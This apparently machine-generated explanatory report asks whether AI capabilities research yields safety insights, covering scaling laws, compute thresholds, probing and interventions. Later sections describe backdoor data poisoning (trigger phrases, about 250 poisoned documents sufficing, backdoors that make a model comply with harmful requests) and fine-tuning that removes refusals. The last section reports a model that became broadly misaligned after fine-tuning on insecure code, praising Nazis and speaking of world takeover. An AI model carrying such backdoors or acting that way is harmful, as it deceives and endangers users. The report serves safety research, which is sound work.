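# Whether research on AI capabilities yields insights for AI safety

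## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities research is work to make AI systems perform better. AI safety research is work to prevent the harm these systems could cause through misuse, error, or the pursuit of goals their designers never intended. People in the field disagree about how the two relate. Some think that nobody can make a system safe without understanding how it works, and that researchers come to understand such systems largely by building them. Others think that faster progress on capabilities mostly shortens the time left for safety work.

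In June 2022 Kaj Sotala, who had earlier researched AI strategy, argued for the value of capabilities research on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Sotala began the post, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, by observing that most of the forum regarded pure capabilities research as harmful, and that hardly anyone mentioned the opposite view even to reject it. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intended.) Much of the thread under the post concerned timing, but one commenter listed what capabilities research might reveal. Researchers could learn how much data matter, what kinds of data a system needs, and how long-term planning emerges. They could also try inserting transparency into a model, so that people can see how it arrives at its outputs, and find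 out whether a system needs separate modules for modelling the world and for modelling reward.

The commenter did not explain why these four things would matter for safety, but the reasons are easy to infer. A developer who knows which data produce a behaviour knows what to filter out, and can estimate how much data an attacker would have to insert to cause it. A system that plans far ahead can reach a harmful outcome through steps that each look harmless. Transparency would let an inspector catch this before the last step. If one identifiable part of a system scores outcomes as good or bad, people might examine or replace that part without changing the rest.

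The same commenter worried that intelligence might not be very hard, and that training one giant decision transformer (a network that predicts actions in sequence, much as a language model predicts words) might be all it takes. In that case, the commenter wrote, "we have major problems", presumably because developers could reach a very capable system by scaling up a simple recipe, without having answered any of the four questions. The commenter guessed that a large language model would not run out of control by itself, since it is trained only to predict the next piece of text, and thought the danger lay in attempts to turn such a model into an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. The commenter was also doubtful about waiting for better models before doing safety work, because there is always a next step in capabilities to wait for, and people may not recognise the final one when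 it comes.

### What counts as capabilities research and what counts as a safety insight

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems perform better or more efficiently, or to learn what drives their performance. *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly defines it as research that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, such as work on more efficient language models or better learning algorithms. This report's definition is slightly wider because it includes experiments that only investigate why systems improve, without improving any themselves.

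A safety insight is a finding that changes what a developer or regulator should do to prevent harm, or how likely a given harm appears. The finding can be bad news, such as evidence that a trusted safeguard fails or that an attack takes fewer resources than people had assumed. A finding counts only if someone can name the decision or estimate it changes.

Capabilities research is defined by its purpose and a safety insight by its result, so a single study can satisfy both definitions, as OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT did. OpenAI took its language model GPT-3 and trained it further on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, a gain in both performance and cost. The tuned models also produced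 fewer false statements and fewer toxic ones, which gave developers a practical way to reduce both. When asked about something it had no information on, InstructGPT produced confident nonsense, like a student bluffing through an exam essay. Sotala saw this as a concrete example of something close to deception, which even a company that wanted only accurate answers already had a commercial reason to study.

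Safety researchers have long argued over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, given the money it makes. Anthropic says it was, because later safety methods, including its own technique of training a model against a written set of principles, would have been impossible without it. Anthropic sells models trained this way, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, the InstructGPT results show an overlap between safety and capabilities, whether or not RLHF is called safety research.

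Writers disagree about how far the overlap extends. A reply in *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI system more useful, then alignment research is by definition part of capabilities research, but a very small part. Cheaper and faster chips, and the software on which developers train networks, advance capabilities without advancing alignment. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post about how AI and safety research interact, says that most research has implications for both in practice. Some of this disagreement comes from what each writer counts. Chip design, for example, accounts for a large share of the improvement in AI but is a small part of what appears in research papers about AI models.

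### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which probabilities it outputs for a given input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, according to the online essay *Scaling Hypothesis*. Parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, and they differ with every input.

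Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Had it given "Paris" only 0.1, the loss would be −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The loss on a whole text of N tokens is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

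During training, an algorithm repeatedly computes whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce this number, and makes the change. Rules of grammar and facts about France can end up in the parameters if they help prediction, even though nobody writes them into the network.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run this procedure over an enormous body of web pages, books and articles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes the result as a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular task. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller, more specific set of examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says this set usually contains thousands to millions of labelled examples. Given a question, a base model may continue with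 more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Fine-tuning on questions with good answers makes an answer the more likely continuation.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of examples of the right output. It tries something and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make actions with high reward more probable. Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, and chess illustrates them. The policy is the part or function of a system that chooses actions, which in chess means selecting a move in a given position. The world model predicts what happens next, including the effects of actions. Here it would predict the position after the move and the opponent's likely reply. The reward model scores how good an outcome is, for instance by rating that later position as nearly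 won. A system with all three can plan. It proposes a move with the policy, predicts the consequences with the world model, scores them with the reward model, and compares the result with that of other moves. The commenter's fourth question is, in effect, whether these functions need separate parts or can share one undivided network.

In a language model the policy is the model itself, and each token is an action. For mathematics or code a program can often check the answer and hand out the reward, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a method in its own right, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check whether a piece of advice is helpful. Developers who use RLHF therefore train a reward model first. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the difference in scores predicts people's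 choices, commonly by the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and if response A leads by one point, about 73% of comparisons should favour it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes the next step, in which the language model produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score to update the language model.

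Sotala described a weakness of this arrangement in the 2022 post. People score answers by how good they look, and answers that look good are often, but not always, correct. With enough optimisation, looking good and being correct will diverge. Another participant in the thread disputed that such an incentive determines what a system ends up caring about, pointing out that people are also rewarded for seeming friendly, and many of them really are. A third thought the two fields differ over reward, because safety research has to find the right reward function, while capabilities research mostly looks for a better algorithm to learn from whatever reward it is given.

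### Reading activations and changing them

Most measurements of AI systems are of their outputs. One commenter under Sotala's post compared this to testing an engine from the outside. An engineer who tries a new design and finds it surprisingly powerful learns only a little from that, but can find out where the power comes from by fitting thermometers and pressure sensors throughout the engine. In a neural network, the equivalent of a sensor is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's activations.

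A language model is given the problem "Anna lives in Oslo. She has 3 apples and buys 2 more. How many apples does she have?" and answers 5. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand such problems with different cities and numbers. For each one, the researcher records the activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the products, and outputs "Norway" if the total exceeds a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on most of the problems and tests them on the rest. If the probe is right 99% of the time, the activations at that point contain information about the country.

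The model may not use this information to answer. In this example it should not, since the number of apples has nothing to do with Oslo. The city was in the input, and a network often retains details that it does nothing to erase. If the probe is a large classifier, it can also compute a fact by combining information in the activations that the network itself never combined. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes and often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

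To find out what information the model uses, a researcher has to make a causal intervention, which means altering an internal activation and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. The researcher runs the model on the same problem with Lima in place of Oslo, copies the activations from that run into the original run at the chosen point, and lets the network finish. If the answer is still 5, the information about the city at that point made no difference to it. The researcher then does the same with 4 apples in place of 3. If the answer changes from 5 to 6, the copied activations carry a number that the model's arithmetic depends on. The two problems differ only in that number, so little else could explain the change.

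Interventions can also mislead. An edit may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The prediction therefore has to be specific, such as an answer of 6, so that a change to gibberish doesn't count as support. An edit that has no effect is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

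If a probe can classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, the model represents something that tracks falsehood. But only an intervention directly tests whether that representation plays any part when the model misleads a user. A safety monitor built on a probe might still be useful without knowing this, but its builder would have less reason to expect it to work on new kinds of lies.

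### Three questions for every case

We can ask three questions about each research result on data, planning, transparency or reward: what the researchers found, what the finding changes for safety, and whether they needed a frontier model to find it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but is far behind the frontier in 2026.

What researchers can claim to have found depends on their evidence. Behaviour in a test, a successful probe and a successful intervention support claims of different strength, and a result in a small network that plays a board game may not carry over to a language model. An explanation of what the finding changes for safety needs to name a decision or risk, such as a filter that developers should now apply to training data, because "a better understanding of AI in general" is too vague.

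Whether the finding required a frontier model is the hardest to establish, because the answer depends on research that did not happen. A safety result is frontier-dependent if nobody could have established it without a frontier model. It is capability-assisted if stronger models improved it but researchers could also have established it with weaker ones. A result's first appearance in a frontier model is weak evidence that it needed one, since the laboratory with the largest model may simply have been the first to look. Repeating the result later in a small model gives much better evidence of whether a frontier model was necessary. A result can also need earlier capabilities research without needing a frontier model. Sotala gave the example of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that was studying language models in 2022. Its work could not have begun before the advances in deep learning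 that produced such models, but this alone does not show that it needed the strongest model of its day.

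## How much data a language model needs

The commenter's question about data has the most exact answer of the four. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fit a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts a model's training loss from its size, its data and its compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).

### The Chinchilla law

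In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice at DeepMind by training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower this rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the results of short runs from readings in the middle of long ones, before the rate had dropped,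 which made short runs look worse than they were.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence continues. A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

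To test the law, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token would be about 14%, compared with 18% for a perfect predictor. Doubling the training tokens would lower the loss by 0.029, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.018.

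DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds the best balance by substituting D = C/(6N) into the law, where C is the budget, and setting the derivative to zero. The best ratio D/N is then proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with the budget. In practice, the ratio is about 20 tokens per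 parameter.

The published constants contradicted that figure, however, since they implied a ratio of about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They work at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and they recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse still. With their own constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366) the best ratio is again about 20. Chinchilla's loss then divides up differently:

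| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The total loss barely changes, but the part that more text could remove falls by more than half. Even the new value of B is uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293.

The constants also depend on the kind of text. For Gopher's compute budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, gives a best model size of 40 billion parameters for one collection of web text and 73 billion for another, although the two figures also come from different fitting methods. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to larger budgets.

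*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget, so it is not the best choice for every purpose. A company that will answer millions of queries also pays to run the model, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that this cost favours smaller models trained on more text. Some developers now use about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

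### When text is scarce

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that a developer can always find new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the stock of web text grows by 3%. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. For the models and data that Muennighoff and colleagues studied, up to four passes were almost as good as new text, and further passes soon added little.

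Kim and colleagues tested an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. When they repeated the text and enlarged the model in the usual way, the loss on text held back from training fell at first and then rose, because the models were fitting peculiarities of the training text. The lowest loss was 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, which discourages such overfitting by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. For the largest models, the best value was 30 times the usual one. Loss now fell steadily with model size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43. Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. For infinitely many infinitely large models, the fitted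 curves give a loss of 3.17.

A developer using the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated performance of a group of infinitely many models. Nobody can train such a group, so a better guide is the largest one the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, which matched the usual method given 3.75 times as much text. Developers also don't have to run the whole group after training. The team had a group of eight models generate text, then trained one model, an eighth of the group's size, on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83% of the group's advantage.

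The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggested that the gain would persist at larger scales. Two papers from 2026 complicate that finding.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, with many passes over the text. In the Chinchilla law the size and data terms are simply added, so a shortage of text should cost a small model and a large one the same amount of loss. In these experiments it cost the large models more. The team therefore proposed a law that ties the two together:

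L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of different tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the scarcer resource dominates. When fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, the new law predicted losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. The team also found that training each model on an extra copy of every passage with random tokens hidden was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, beyond the gain from strong weight decay.

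A month later, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, normally between 0 and 1, is the value of each. The benefit levels off at a ceiling, R*, which they express as a multiple of the original text:

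η × D′/D = R* × (1 − e^(−(D′/D)/R*))

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens and R* is 2. Three extra passes add 30 billion repeated tokens, which are worth about 15.5 billion new ones. The repeated tokens can never be worth more than 20 billion new ones, however many passes the developer makes.

The ceiling falls as models grow and as text per parameter increases. The fitted constants give a ceiling of about 4 for repetition in a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. When Qin and colleagues extrapolated to larger models, four passes were the right number only at around 3 billion parameters, and larger models benefited from fewer passes. Paraphrasing stopped helping at about 7 billion parameters.

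These results fit poorly with the constant gain that Kim and colleagues predicted. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Qin and colleagues did not average several models, but their experiments used up to 30 billion tokens of original text. Neither team trained a model near frontier size from scratch. The gain for the largest models is therefore probably smaller than a factor of five.

### Forecasting a shortage of text

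Knowing reliably when AI progress will slow would help people decide how quickly safety measures have to be ready. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year if compute grows fourfold each year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the public internet contains about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text and says that training datasets are already approaching this limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the supply will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025).

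Doubling the use developers get from their text would postpone the shortage by about a year. Training on the same text four times would therefore postpone it by about two years if every pass were as good as new text, and by less if Qin and colleagues are right about large models. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter run out of text with less compute.

None of this predicts when progress will slow. Doubling the text from 10^13 tokens would lower the loss by 0.017 with the original constants and by 0.008 with Epoch's, but no scaling law predicts how such a difference would affect a model's abilities. Nor does the fitted value of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited text and compute, show where progress must stop. Kim and colleagues estimated this loss at 1.89 to 1.96, while Xu and colleagues, who drew on the same source of web text but used a different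 formula, obtained 0.306.

Developers can also get around the shortage of text in ways that these laws do not account for. They can train on images and other kinds of data, or have a model write solutions to math and programming problems and keep those that pass an automatic check. A government that delayed safety rules because text was running out would be relying on a slowdown that the laws do not predict.

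### Who can train a powerful model

A regulator who wants to know which organisations to watch can start from the cost of training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the text and compute at which each model size is the best choice:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 |
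| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Suppose one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. An organisation with 1,000 such chips could train the 67-billion-parameter model in about 17 days. Training the trillion-parameter model would take that organisation ten years, but an organisation with 100,000 chips could do it in five weeks. We can therefore use chip counts to estimate which organisations could train a model of a given loss from scratch.

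The list leaves out groups that avoid most of the cost by starting from someone else's model, either by fine-tuning a strong model they download or by training a small model on a large one's outputs. It also goes out of date as better methods reach the same loss with less compute.

### What a compute threshold measures

Some regulation applies only to models whose training took more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Scaling laws offer some support for this approach. For a given training method, the amount of compute limits how low the loss can go, so a model far below the threshold is unlikely to reach as low a pretraining loss as the best models above it.

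That limit moves, however, as developers learn to divide compute better between model size and training data. With Epoch's constants, a developer who follows the 20-token rule reaches Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. If a regulator had set a threshold just under Gopher's compute in 2021, an equally good model could have fallen below it a year later because of one paper on this division. Legislators who use compute thresholds should therefore plan to revise them, and they can use scaling experiments to work out by how much.

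When text is scarce, compute can overstate how much a model has learned, because repeated passes over the same text count fully as compute but teach the model less than new text would. Two models trained with the same compute may therefore differ widely in loss. When a model is trained on another model's outputs, the final run may use little compute because most of it went into the models that produced the text. A legal threshold captures this only if it counts their compute too. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also adds compute and ability, and the Chinchilla law covers neither.

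### From loss to particular abilities

The main weakness of all these forecasts is that loss is an average over every token in a text. Suppose predicting one token in a million requires finding a security flaw in a program. If the probability a model assigns to those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by 0.0000045. No one would notice this in a loss curve, although the model has gained an ability that matters a great deal for safety.

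Xu and colleagues observed that a small change in average loss can hide large changes on individual tokens. Training with hidden tokens lowered the average loss of their largest model by only 0.03, but the loss changed by at least 1 on about 12% of tokens, falling on 6.6% and rising on 5.4%. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on a test of yes-or-no questions but hardly changed on most other tests. The increase is hard to interpret because guessing would score 50%.

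Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was similarly uneven. It scored 76% on exam questions about computer security, compared with Gopher's 65%, and 54% on virology, compared with 47%. In college mathematics it did worse, scoring 32% to Gopher's 37%. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best overall MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla beat that in March 2022.

Lower loss did not reduce every harmful behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Chinchilla answered 43.6% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. But the two models produced text with almost the same toxicity. The scaling laws also weight all tokens equally, so they cannot show what happens when a developer filters out dangerous material or an attacker plants a few poisoned documents.

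Qin and colleagues provide evidence that loss is a useful guide to average ability. Models with the same loss had about the same average score on standard tests, whether they had learned from new, repeated or paraphrased text. But the models were too small to score much above chance on some mathematics and programming problems, so the team instead measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers. That probability can rise smoothly for a long time before a model solves its first problem. A developer who wants to know when a dangerous ability appears has to test for it directly, or follow measures such as the length of the tasks that models complete.

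### Stronger models from less text

Developers can use all of these results immediately to make models stronger. Chinchilla was the first demonstration, since it outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute and cost less to run. Kim and colleagues gave another by training eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion tokens using other researchers' standard settings. The team calculated that this was a 17.5-fold saving in text. Such savings help most where text is scarce, including in specialised fields that a regulator might want to keep models from learning.

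Scaling laws benefit safety less directly. Regulators can use them as a reason to revise compute thresholds and to estimate roughly who can train which models, but both uses depend on further assumptions about chips, methods and abilities.

Little of this knowledge required a frontier model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most 16 billion parameters, when the largest existing models had over 500 billion, and trained Chinchilla to confirm that the law held at a larger scale. The safety uses of the law are therefore capability-assisted. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the law's constants without training any models.

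## Which data matter and how few examples change behaviour

Scaling laws describe a model's average performance, but safety can depend on a tiny part of the training data. An attacker may plant a few hundred texts in a dataset of billions of tokens, or a company may unknowingly fine-tune a model on a few thousand bad examples. Three experiments from 2025 measured how small amounts of data affect a model and what happens when a developer leaves a dangerous topic out of the training data.

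### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means placing texts in a model's training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be harder to attack than small ones, because developers train larger models on more text.

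Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

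They chose a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise. They measured it by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The models continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the team compared the two sets of outputs. A rise in perplexity of 50 already meant visibly worse text. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

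The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens) and 0.00016% of the largest (260 billion). The attack still worked when the percentage was 43 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text it had trained on in between.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution. The backdoor probably also survives because clean text rarely contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied poisoning without a trigger in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a larger share of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as C × ε^a,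 where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants. In this case, clean and corrupted text push the same predictions in different directions, so adding clean text should help.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

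The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that reliably establishing a hidden misuse of software tools in a 4-billion-parameter model took about 1,000 poisoned examples, although their share of the data again made no clear difference. Clean data can also matter in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), where the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, adding clean examples could strengthen the effect of the same poisoned ones, but a large amount of clean data weakened it again when poisoned examples were few. Treating the number needed as nearly constant is therefore a good approximation over a wide range of dataset sizes, but it doesn't always hold.

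The largest gap in the evidence is whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another, without a trigger, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on clean data, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, but a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. That is encouraging for large models, but Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that backdoors inserted after pretraining persisted better in larger models. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for harder attacks such as poisoning pretraining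 data to get past a model's safeguards.

Even with these gaps, the result means that a developer can't assume a huge dataset dilutes an attack, and has to search the data for poisoned texts and test the finished model for backdoors. In these experiments, a filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few to work, although an attacker could respond by adding more. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned texts first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model, but this advantage exists only if developers do inspect them.

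### Leaving out a dangerous topic

Developers can also remove texts from the training data to prevent a model from learning something. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer can fine-tune such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned dangerous information would be harder to misuse. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and others on versions without most of the text related to biological threats.

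The team flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strict filter removed all flagged documents. A milder version had a small text classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase of training, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. To keep the number of training tokens equal, the team repeated a little of the remaining text, which has almost no downside at this scale.

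To measure what the models had failed to learn, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

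The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

The main advantage of filtering was that it was harder to undo. When the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with other safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. Safeguards added after pretraining mostly suppress knowledge the model still has, whereas an attacker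 has to teach a filtered model the subject.

Filtering fails when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models then answered well, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The team notes that a person with a search tool could find the same text without the model. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but a model can also explain what it finds.

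The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers. The company could keep sensitive biology out of the model and give vetted researchers a version connected to a database on the subject.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but removing text alone was simpler and worked better. The false information brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it familiarised them with the test's vocabulary.

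These results come from small models and exam questions. They don't show whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from the biology that the filter leaves in.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Even if a developer keeps dangerous topics out of pretraining, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can still make a model harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and spoke of taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

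The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how common the problem was.

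Two control models stayed aligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment on these questions. It seemed to matter that the answers looked like those of someone who secretly wants to harm the user.

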